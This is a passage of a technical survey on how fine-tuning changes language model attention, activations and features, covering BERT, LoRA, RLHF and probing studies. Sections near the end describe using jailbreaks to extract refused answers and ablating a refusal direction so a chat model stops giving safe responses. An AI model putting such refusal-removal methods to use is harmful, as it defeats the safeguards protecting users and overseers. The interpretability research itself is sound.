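Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. One version of the classifier used only the activation at a special first token, and the other used the average activation over all tokens. When the classifier used only the first token, the entropy of that token's attention rose sharply in the last three layers, and the earth mover's distance from the base model's attention was greatest in layers 11 and 12. When it used the average, both changes were small.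 The task was the same in both versions, so the size of the attention change depended heavily on where the classifier took its input. Mosbach and colleagues infer that the first token had to gather information from more of the sentence, which is also an alternative explanation for higher probe accuracy at that position.

All of these measures need a baseline. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) uses the divergence between two models with the same structure, size and training data but slightly different training strategies. It treats only divergences above that level as relatively large. However, the study averages attention patterns across heads before comparing models, so opposite changes in two heads can cancel out.

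### What the weights leave out

A changed pattern need not change what a head does. Take the row that moved from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and suppose the first two tokens have the same value vector, (1, 0), while the third has (0, 1). Before fine-tuning the head's output is

0.7(1, 0) + 0.2(1, 0) + 0.1(0, 1) = (0.9, 0.1)

and afterwards it is

0.4(1, 0) + 0.5(1, 0) + 0.1(0, 1) = (0.9, 0.1)

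The attention patterns diverge by 0.21 nats, but the head's output is identical because the attention weight moved between two tokens from which the head copies the same information.

A head's output can also change when its attention pattern does not. Suppose the attention row stays at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but fine-tuning changes the first token's value vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The output then changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8), although every measure of attention change is zero.

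As a partial remedy, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of each weighted vector, ‖α_ij v_j‖, after the head's full transformation. A token with a large weight and a tiny value vector then counts for little. But length doesn't capture direction, and in the reverse example the first token's vector has length 0.7 both before and after. Comparing the head's output vectors directly would detect the change in direction.

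### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their weight on a single token, usually the first, regardless of the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink. It is often at the position where Sun and colleagues found extremely large activations. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, cite an estimate that about 80 per cent of attention in a typical Llama-3.1-405B prompt goes to the start marker.

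A researcher can keep the attention sink in the comparison, or drop it and rescale the other weights to sum to one. Researchers rarely report which they did in their papers, though the choice can reverse the result. Papamichalis and Ruane give an example with three heads that also applies to a base model and two fine-tunes. With the sink listed first, the base model's attention row is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), the first fine-tune's is (0.70, 0.24, 0.06), and the second's is (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). If the sink is included, the cosine similarity to the base row is 0.969 for the first fine-tune and 0.996 for the second, so the second looks less changed. If the sink is dropped, the similarities are 1.00 and 0.47, because the first fine-tune still divides its remaining attention four to one, as the base model does, while the second reverses that ratio.

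In ten pretrained models, between 17 and 47 per cent of judgments about which of two heads was more similar to a third flipped when Papamichalis and Ruane changed the treatment of the sink. Entropy has the same problem. If s is the sink's weight and π is the rest of the row, rescaled to sum to one, then

H(p) = H_b(s) + (1 − s) H(π)

where H_b(s) is the entropy of the two-way split between the sink and everything else. Once the sink holds more than half the weight, further growth pulls H(p) down even if the head divides the rest exactly as before. They found that sink growth accounted for 30 per cent of the fall in entropy during the training of a 70-million-parameter model, 95 per cent at 1 billion parameters and 79 per cent at 1.4 billion. They recommend reporting s and H(π) separately.

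KL divergence splits similarly, with the change outside the sink multiplied by 1 − s. If the sink's share stays at 80 per cent and the other three tokens share the rest as in the worked example, the divergence falls from 0.21 to 0.04 nats. A head with a strong sink can therefore redirect most of its remaining attention and still show only a small divergence.

### What researchers found in BERT's heads

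Much of the early work on attention patterns used BERT, whose base version has 12 layers of 12 heads. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the pre-trained model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and examined every head. Some heads followed position alone. Four put more than half their attention weight on the previous token, and five did so on the next token. Other heads matched grammatical relations, which the researchers tested by checking whether the word with the highest weight was the correct one. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 87 per cent accuracy, against 40 per cent for always choosing a word at the best fixed distance. Another linked words such as "the" to their nouns with 94 per cent accuracy, against 52 per cent. No head did well across all relations, with the best scoring 34.5 per cent, against 26.3 per cent for always choosing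 the next word.

BERT also has a kind of sink, the [SEP] marker that separates pieces of text. In layers 6 to 10, it received more than half of all attention. Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to [SEP] when their usual function doesn't apply. In the direct-object head, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. In support of this idea, they calculated that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to [SEP] had very little effect on BERT's predictions.

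All these patterns existed before any fine-tuning. To see how fine-tuning changed them, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT separately on seven language tasks, including sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and question answering. For each head, they flattened the attention pattern into a list of weights, took the cosine similarity between the lists from before and after fine-tuning, and averaged it over up to 1,000 examples. The last two layers changed most on six of the seven tasks. Fine-tuning raised scores by 35.9 points on average, and the researchers concluded that the last two layers encode the task-specific features behind the gain.

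The first result is a sound description, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Before fine-tuning, the model scored close to chance on several tasks (49.1 per cent on two-way sentiment classification, for example), so the 35.9 points include everything the whole network learned about giving answers in the required form. As with activations, the largest values dominate the cosine similarity, and in BERT these are usually the weights on [SEP] and the start marker [CLS]. Kovaleva and colleagues found heads that attended more to nouns, direct objects or negation after fine-tuning, but their weights on these words were negligible compared with those on the two markers.

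They tested more directly whether the patterns mattered by disabling heads. They replaced a head's attention weights with equal weights on every token, so that information still flowed but the learned pattern was gone. On every task, disabling at least one head improved the score, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. Disabling all 12 heads in the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. This should not be taken as a reliable improvement, because RTE has fewer than 300 validation examples, so the gain is about nine more correct answers, and it is the best result from 12 layers tried on each of several tasks.

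Two heads linked words that were related in meaning. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, both linked "agitated" to "he". Disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks, so a head's attention pattern can be easy to interpret even if the head makes no measurable difference to the fine-tuned model's performance.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

DeRose and colleagues built a tool that traces attention backwards from BERT's classification to show how the base and fine-tuned models differ on a particular sentence. In one example, a model fine-tuned to match questions with answers linked the question word "what" to the phrase that answered it, while the base model did not. Using these traces to explain the classification assumes that heavily weighted tokens are responsible for the output, which researchers had been debating since 2019.

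In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention explains a model's predictions. They mainly used recurrent networks, which predate transformers and read text one word at a time. Each model had a single attention layer that combined the words' hidden states just before the prediction. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction.

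The first test compared attention weights with the sensitivity of the output to each word and with the change in output from deleting the word. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between attention and sensitivity was about 0.37 on film reviews but only 0.08 to 0.13 on one news-topic task. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, the film-review figure rose to about 0.65, which suggests that the correlation was low partly because recurrent networks mix information between words. After a recurrent network has read a sentence, the hidden state at "waste" also contains information about the words around it.

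For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights 100 times per text and recorded how much the output changed. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model put heavy weight on "waste". Concentrating the weight on "was" instead gave the same prediction, and a typical shuffle changed the output by 0.006. For many texts, the search found weights whose Jensen–Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. The clearest exception was identifying diabetes from hospital records. For patients the model judged to have the disease, changing the weights changed the output, probably because a few words determined the prediction.

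In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with components trained alongside the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those components and chose new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, which makes its success unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one possible.

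They proposed four tests. The first replaced learned attention with equal weights throughout training. On two news tasks, this lowered F1 by less than one point, so those tasks could provide little evidence for or against attention as an explanation. The second trained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies by chance. It varied little for short film-review sentences but a lot for hospital patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights found for those patients are less surprising.

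In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave a model's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should help this network too. In the fourth, they trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the first model's. They then ran the third test on this adversarial model's weights. The scores are F1, with a maximum of 1.

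| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were the most useful on three of the four tasks, and the adversary's were much worse on those three. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter, and different weights that yield the same predictions don't necessarily explain them equally well. But the adversarial results partly support Jain and Wallace. On long film reviews, one adversarial model had an F1 of 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902, even though the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention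 weights was 0.405. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone looking for the one true link between a model's inputs and outputs.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Attention weights can offer a plausible reason for a prediction, even if other reasons would fit as well, but they are not enough on their own to identify what actually produced it. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reached a similar middle position. Serrano and Smith changed the weights in trained classifiers and found that attention "noisily predicts" how important parts of the input are, and that rankings based on gradients often did better. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides in the original dispute relied mainly on experiments, and cites later work arguing that the answer depends on the task.

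These results do not carry over directly to large language models, which have hundreds of heads across many layers. The mixing problem is probably worse there, because by the middle layers each position already contains information from many others. The adversary experiment is the most relevant to comparisons before and after fine-tuning, because it shows that two trained models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. A change in attention is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model reaches its answers differently.

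### Attention during fine-tuning for document relevance

In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Perlman, Nijasure and Allan measured attention changes and tested whether the layers where the changes occur matter for performance. They examined RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA to score how relevant a passage is to a search query. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and LoRA updated both the attention and MLP blocks in every layer.

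To find out where the attention updates mattered, the researchers switched some of them off by restoring the base model's attention weights. They left the updates on in only one part of the network in "keep" tests, and everywhere except that part in "omit" tests. The MLP updates stayed on throughout. For each of 50 queries, each version ranked one relevant passage and 99 random ones. The researchers scored the rankings with NDCG, which is 1 when the relevant passage always comes first. The base model scored 0.199 and the fully tuned model 0.911.

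Layers 10 to 18 mattered most in both kinds of test. Keeping the attention updates in a six-layer window within this range raised the score more than 0.4 above the base model's, which is more than half of the full gain. Part of that rise may come from the MLP updates, which the base model lacks, so the differences between windows are more informative than any single gain. Omitting layers 13 to 18 caused the largest drop.

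Separately, the researchers measured attention in the base and fully tuned models on 1,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages. They excluded attention to the first token, which was always the sink, and calculated what share of the remainder went to three kinds of token pair:

| Feature | Definition | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical matching | Both tokens belong to the same word or to identical words | Mostly down from layer 11, up in the last layer |
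| Rarity sensitivity | The head attends to a token in an uncommon word | Up in layers 8–19, down in layers 20–32 |
| Document–query interaction | A passage token attends to a query token | Up in layers 8–22 |

The researchers counted all but about the 180 most frequent words as uncommon, so rarity sensitivity mostly separates content words from words such as "the" and "of".

The fall in lexical matching is surprising in a model trained to match passages to queries. It probably occurs because the measure counts a token attending to itself as a match. Perlman and colleagues also tried counting only passage tokens attending to identical words in the query. Across windows, growth in this attention had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how much the updates helped. The correlation was also 0.92 for rarity sensitivity, but 0.71 for document–query interaction and 0.37 for the original lexical measure.

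The correlations are less precise than they look, because neighbouring six-layer windows share five of their layers, so the 27 windows in a 32-layer model provide far fewer than 27 independent observations. With smaller windows, the correlation for rarity sensitivity stayed near 0.8, while the one for lexical matching fell as low as 0.06. A second version of the model, trained to rank whole documents, also depended most on its middle layers, roughly 7 to 16. Attention from document to query again rose in the layers that mattered, but the three features did not all behave the same way in the two versions.

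The keep and omit tests are interventions, so they support a causal claim about which layers' attention updates improve ranking in this model. They do not show that the three attention features cause the improvement. Restoring a layer's attention weights can also restore what its heads copy, which the attention measurements cannot detect. A change in the pattern at layer 15 may also come from updates in earlier layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found little relation between changed and important layers on other tasks, so the overlap seen here may not be general. Perlman and colleagues describe their account as correlational. To test whether attention to rare words improves the rankings, a researcher could return only those attention weights in the tuned model to their base values and rank the passages again.

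## The case that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing representations

On this view, pre-training builds nearly all of a model's representations. To predict text on every subject, a model must learn to distinguish languages, topics, tones and much else. Fine-tuning uses far less data and usually a lower learning rate, so it mostly changes which of these distinctions affect the output. If the view is right, the activations should contain much the same information, encoded in much the same way, but the model should use it differently. There is good evidence that the information stays much the same, and mixed evidence that its encoding does. The evidence that the model uses the information differently is often indirect.

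### Early evidence from BERT

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and dependency parsing (identifying which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically). They then refitted probes for eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Of the 24 scores, 21 fell, but 14 of them fell by less than one point and the largest drop was 2.9 points. Many of these drops are hard to distinguish from the 0.7-point variation between fine-tuning runs. By comparison, probes given only BERT's input vectors, before any layer had added context, scored 6 to 24 points lower than probes on the full model.

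These results are good evidence that the information survived, but they don't show whether its encoding changed, because the probes were small neural networks trained separately on each model and could have adapted to a rotation. Merchant and colleagues also noted that models fine-tuned on such tasks often rely on shortcuts, such as how many words two sentences share. They suggested that the grammatical information was still there but did not always contribute to the answer.

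Their representational similarity analysis (RSA) showed most of the change near the output. After fine-tuning on sentence inference, the second-to-last layer still had an RSA score of 0.84 against the base model. After fine-tuning on question answering, the layers up to layer 7 stayed close to the base model and the later ones diverged. Consistent with this, freezing layers during fine-tuning barely reduced accuracy on sentence inference unless the last two layers were frozen too.

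Dependency parsing was the exception. Activations began to diverge from the base model's at layer 4 or 5, and freezing fewer of the lower layers was enough to hurt performance. A probe for phrase structure gained 4.4 points, while one for relations such as cause and effect lost 2.5. The reuse view does not easily explain this result. Earlier studies had found a lot of syntax in BERT before any fine-tuning, yet fine-tuning still changed a large part of the network to make that information easier to extract.

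Zhou and Srikumar tested whether the larger changes in BERT's upper layers preserved the relative distances between label clusters. Even in those layers, the distances before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5, and they concluded that fine-tuning changes the higher layers only "slightly". That word seems too weak, since a correlation of 0.5 means that the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones.

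They also showed that fine-tuning can make information harder to extract. A probe for the function of prepositions was 87.8 per cent accurate on the base model. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, which gives all prepositions the same label, accuracy fell to 83.2 per cent, and each of the 40 function clusters had moved closer to its nearest neighbour. Fine-tuning on a related preposition task raised accuracy to 88.5 per cent. How easily a probe can extract information after fine-tuning therefore depends partly on whether the new task requires that information.

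### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known statement of the reuse view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (2023) proposed in work on chatbots. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for alignment. *LIMA* used 1,000 varied prompts with answers in one consistent, helpful style. As Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Drift*, fine-tuning on this set produced a model competitive with fully trained assistants.

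This evidence is behavioural and covers a narrow range of tasks. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues that LIMA and its successors mainly tested chat, where a mostly stylistic change can be enough, rather than tasks that need reasoning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that nobody had defined "knowledge" and "capabilities" precisely. Some critics took the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after very little training, which its supporters need not accept. Examining the models' internals avoids some of this ambiguity.

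### Wrappers around old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed a more exact version of the view, in which a fine-tuned model often keeps an old ability f and learns a small transformation g of its result, called a wrapper, so that it computes g(f(x)). They tested this on small transformers trained on artificial tasks, which let them control what pre-training had taught.

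In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter appeared in a string. In one version, 99.9 per cent of the counting examples asked about the letter a and 0.1 per cent about b. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that always contained one more b than a. A model that could already count a's could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one, and this "add one" step would be the wrapper.

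When the researchers fine-tuned at a hundredth of the pre-training learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and damaged its performance on b's. Linear probes could also still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations. The model therefore still had this information, but a small part of the network was preventing it from using the information as it had before.

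Jain and colleagues also tried reverse fine-tuning, training the model on its original task again to see how quickly the old ability returned. The model took about 3,000 steps to count a's perfectly, modestly fewer than the 4,500 for a comparison model pre-trained on b's. The ability returned much faster, in 100 to 1,000 steps, when the base model had already had plenty of practice with both letters.

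A more realistic test used models that write simple children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. Before retraining, two of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12 per cent of their stories, the same as a control model that had never seen twists in pre-training. After 30 steps of retraining, those two reached 56 and 44 per cent, while the control reached 31 per cent. The other fine-tuned models also did better than the control, but they are weaker evidence that a hidden ability had survived because they were still writing twists in 31 to 69 per cent of stories before retraining.

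The counting experiment's design favoured the wrapper hypothesis, because the researchers made sure that the model already had a useful ability and that a trivial adjustment to it would work. With a learning rate ten times higher, and data in which the "add one" shortcut sometimes failed, a model with almost no practice on b's did learn to count them. Fine-tuning can therefore produce wrappers when an old ability is close enough to the new task and the weights change little, but the experiment doesn't show how often real fine-tuning meets those conditions.

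### One circuit in four models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for reuse in a full-sized language model. They gave Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it lists of what was in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...", and asked what one of the boxes contained. The fine-tuned models were Vicuna, trained on chatbot conversations, and two models trained on arithmetic, Goat (using LoRA) and FLoat (using full fine-tuning). None of the three had trained on the box task, but the arithmetic models were much better at it than Llama-7B.

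The researchers looked for the heads responsible by replacing the signals passing between heads with signals from a scrambled prompt. They kept the heads whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer, and after pruning, a circuit of 72 attention heads remained in the base model. Some of these heads detect where in the list the queried box appeared, others pass that position to the last token, and a final group uses it to find the object and copy its name. When the researchers copied in the position signal from another prompt whose answer was the third object, the model tended to name the third object in the current prompt's list.

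They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models by replacing the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, base circuit only | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 0.01 or less, so the circuit clearly survived fine-tuning. But the last column overstates the case for reuse, because the base model already scored 0.66, and most of the 0.89 recovered in Goat was therefore there before fine-tuning. Of the 0.16 that Goat gained, the old circuit on its own provides 0.07, and in FLoat it provides 0.06. When the researchers searched for circuits in these two models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original ones. The added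 heads did the same jobs as the old ones, which fits the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism, though it did so partly by adding heads to the circuit.

The most useful result on encoding comes from activation patching between models. Prakash and colleagues ran the base model and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Copying the heads that fetch the object's name raised the base model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. This is partly expected, because those heads directly help set the next token, and both models must represent upcoming tokens in a form that nearly the same output layer can read. Copying the heads that pass on the object's position also gave a substantial gain. Later heads have to interpret this position signal, so the base model could benefit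 only if fine-tuning had kept the encoding of position largely compatible.

The study therefore supports reuse on all three counts, and its evidence includes interventions as well as observations. However, it covers only one task and three fine-tunes of one model.

### Answers behind a refusal

If safety training only changes what a model says, the answers it withholds should still be readable from its activations. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested this on three chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked questions the models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of people in a given country or occupation, and got numerical answers by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. These answers show only what the models say and are not evidence of the real figures.

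They then gave each model a neutral prompt that did not mention the attribute, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation. They trained a linear probe to predict the jailbroken answer from the activation at the last token. For the average IQ of countries, the correlation between predictions and answers was above 0.8 in all three models. In the largest, Gemma-2-9B, the correlation was around 0.7 for most of the attributes tested.

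Next they trained probes on the base models, which answer without a jailbreak, and applied them unchanged to the chat models. For many attributes of countries and occupations, these probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models. This supports the claim about encoding. So do the truthfulness direction, which barely moved in Llama-3.1-8B, and the harmfulness probes, which transferred to distilled models. Transfer was much less reliable for political figures and invented names, though in many of those cases probes trained on the chat models also did poorly.

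The correlations alone don't establish what the probes detect. A probe could predict a model's guesses about national IQ fairly well from a country's wealth or region, which we would expect the model to represent. In that case, the transfer would show that fine-tuning preserved ordinary facts about countries, which the model can use to construct an offensive answer when jailbroken.

Shrivastava and Holtzman also tried to show that the chat models use this information. They had the models compare up to 15,000 pairs for each type of subject, and turned the choices into a ranking. In Gemma-2-9B, the rankings of occupations by IQ and by share of women correlated above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. But these were among the best cases, the researchers reported the best layer for each, and the comparisons required a jailbreak. They did not test whether changing the activations changed the choices,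 so it is still unclear whether the models use the information.

### Old features in new situations

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features become active, which they call feature drift. Their sparse autoencoders each had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once. As noted earlier, base models' dictionaries reconstructed chat activations with a small loss, and most of that loss came from the change in text rather than the change in model. Switching from web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, and then replacing the base model with the chat model added only 2 to 3 per cent.

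One explanation would be that the two models' activations are nearly identical. To test this, the researchers selected tokens where the cosine similarity between the activations was below 0.9, about 13 to 17 per cent of the total. On these tokens, the two models shared only 10 to 50 per cent of their active features, and the dictionary's squared error was 30 to 70 per cent of the squared difference between the two activations. The researchers reasonably take this to mean that the dictionary captures much of what is specific to the chat model, but with an error that large, the chat model could also have features the base model never had.

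The researchers tested the idea on refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They combined the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat model to approximate its refusal direction. The approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction, so it missed about three-quarters of the true direction's squared length. Yet ablating it cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, as much as ablating the true direction did. Adding the approximation made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. When the researchers instead chose the 64 features by their response in the base model, ablating the resulting direction left about 70 per cent of responses safe, and adding it caused almost no refusals.

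This is strong evidence that directions already present in the base model can control refusal in the chat model, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning leaves encoding unchanged. Only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both lists, so harmful requests mostly activated different features in the two models. In the earlier two-number example, this is like moving harmful requests from one axis to the other without adding an axis. Some of the mismatch may come from the inputs, because the chat model's prompts used its template and the base model's were plain text.

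### Where supervised fine-tuning changes the network

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the early BERT comparisons on modern models. They chose Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters because each had a version trained with SFT but no later preference or reinforcement learning stage. In the largest model, the CKA score between base and fine-tuned activations stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average activation also moved little until the last five layers, where it shifted sharply.

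The pattern from BERT seems to hold at a much larger scale, but the CKA scores need some discounting. They came from 1,000 texts with 4,096 coordinates each, and even two unrelated random tables of that size would score about 0.80. The researchers also averaged over every token, including the first, whose very large values can make two models look alike. A high CKA score also does not show that any particular direction stayed the same.

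The layers that change most during fine-tuning may not be the ones that matter most. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned selected blocks of layers with LoRA and tested the models on grade-school mathematics. Training one middle block, a fifth of the network, gave OLMo2-7B an accuracy of 37.5 per cent, compared with 28 per cent when they spread a similar number of trained parameters across all layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the top block gave 13.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for all layers. The middle layers can therefore stay geometrically stable and still be the best place to learn a task, which fits the view that fine-tuning makes small adjustments to existing representations.

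### Reinforcement learning

Supporters of the reuse view also cite the sparsity figures given earlier, which suggest that reinforcement learning changes few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues also reported that separate runs changed many of the same weights. With two different random seeds, about 60 per cent of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. In two further experiments, they retrained models, updating only the weights that had changed before, and got nearly the same final weights and equal or better test scores. They suggest that reinforcement learning repeatedly finds a partly reusable structure in the pre-trained model.

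Rounding could explain at least some of the overlap more simply. The effect that Miahi and Belilovsky described hides changes in large weights more readily than changes in small ones. Two runs from the same base model start with the same small weights, so they would tend to show changes in the same places even if their underlying updates had little in common.

A sparse update can still be complex. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had over 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank, so they could affect activations in almost every direction. They also found that the changes were spread evenly across layers, whereas *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most of them in the intermediate layers and reported that more weights change as training continues. All these findings are about weights, so they make reuse more plausible but do not directly support any of the claims about information,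 encoding or use.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared activations directly. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems, either with SFT on a teacher's worked solutions or with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of common sense fell from 78 to 30 per cent after SFT, but only to 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning raised the score from 20 per cent, which is chance on this five-option test, to 51 per cent. It seems unlikely that mathematics problems taught the model common sense, and more likely that it learned to apply or express what it already knew.

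To compare the models' features, the researchers trained crosscoders, which give every feature one direction in the base model and another in the fine-tuned model. They scored each feature by the relative lengths of the two:

score = |d_tuned| / (|d_base| + |d_tuned|)

A score near 0.5 means both models have the feature, a score near 1 means only the fine-tuned model has it, and a score near 0 means only the base model does. Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT produced many features above 0.8 and a noticeable number near 0, while reinforcement learning produced few of either. Because the score compares vector lengths and not angles, a feature that had changed direction would still count as shared. The result is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning preserves information than that it preserves how the information is encoded.

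Shi and colleagues also looked for features responsible for the wider improvement. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learned model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the reinforcement-learned model on all five general tests. This left 50 features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model. Setting these features to zero made the reinforcement-learned models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of the questions, depending on the test. Increasing their activation in the base models corrected 13 to 56 per cent.

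The researchers conclude that the base models already had the knowledge but did not naturally activate it. This would be a clear case of fine-tuning changing how a model uses its existing representations, but the second intervention is not decisive evidence for it. The base model had answered all these multiple-choice questions wrong, so any disturbance that made it choose again would correct some by luck, perhaps a quarter of them with four options. Raising the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the gain is specific to the features the researchers raised.

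The difference between the two training methods is better supported, and it suggests that the reuse view fits reinforcement learning better than SFT. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model can already produce, so it needs fewer new features. SFT on a teacher's solutions trains the model to imitate text it might never have written. In this comparison, SFT added and dropped many more features, although both models started from the same weights and were trained on the same problems.

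## The case that fine-tuning moves or builds representations

The evidence for reuse comes mostly from things a model could already do before fine-tuning, such as parsing sentences or tracking what is in a box. Refusal of harmful requests is a good place to look for representations that fine-tuning has moved or built, because developers add this behaviour deliberately and a model trained only to predict text has little use for it.

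If fine-tuning moves a representation, a probe fitted to the base model will find the same information along a different direction, whereas if fine-tuning builds the representation, no probe of the same kind will find it in the base model. In both cases, a direction found in one model should work poorly in the other, so a direction that works in both is evidence that the models share a representation. Du and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B and its fine-tuned versions, and the results depended on the property tested.

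### Factual knowledge

The researchers used activation patching to find where the models process a fact. They gave each model pairs of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. They then copied one activation at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and recorded how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They did this for every layer and token position and averaged the results over 25 to 487 pairs, which gave a map of where the fact affects the answer.

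Across seven sets of statements, the base model's maps correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 with those of the SFT and Instruct models. One set came from the SFT model's training data, so the result also covers facts that appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning hardly changes where a model stores knowledge.

These correlations probably overstate the agreement. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so the maps may agree largely because both are mostly zeros. Individual values still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The important positions were the city, the country and the last token, which any model would need to use. An unrelated model with the same number of layers would therefore be a useful baseline.

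The maps also don't show whether the two models encode a fact in the same way, so Du and colleagues tested this by copying activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned models, but activations from the fine-tuned models often failed in the base model. They conclude that fine-tuning keeps the old knowledge representations and develops new ones.

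A simple rotation would not produce this asymmetry, because each model's later layers would work only with that model's encoding, and copying activations between models would fail both ways. The fine-tuned models can evidently still use the old encoding. Their own activations may use a new one, or they may contain the old one along with other material that disrupts the base model. Copying only the part along the base model's true–false direction would help separate these explanations. If that worked, the fine-tuned activations would still contain the old encoding.

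### Truthfulness

The direction that separates true from false statements gives a clearer result. The researchers computed it in each model as a difference of means over five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. They used it as a probe and as a steering vector to reverse the model's answers. In the table, a steering effect of 1 would mean a complete reversal.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Base probe on Instruct | Instruct probe on Instruct | Steering Instruct, base direction | Steering Instruct, own direction |
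|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 95.9% | 94.7% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7% | 92.2% | 88.7% | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 95.1% | 96.2% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 0.66 | 0.62 |

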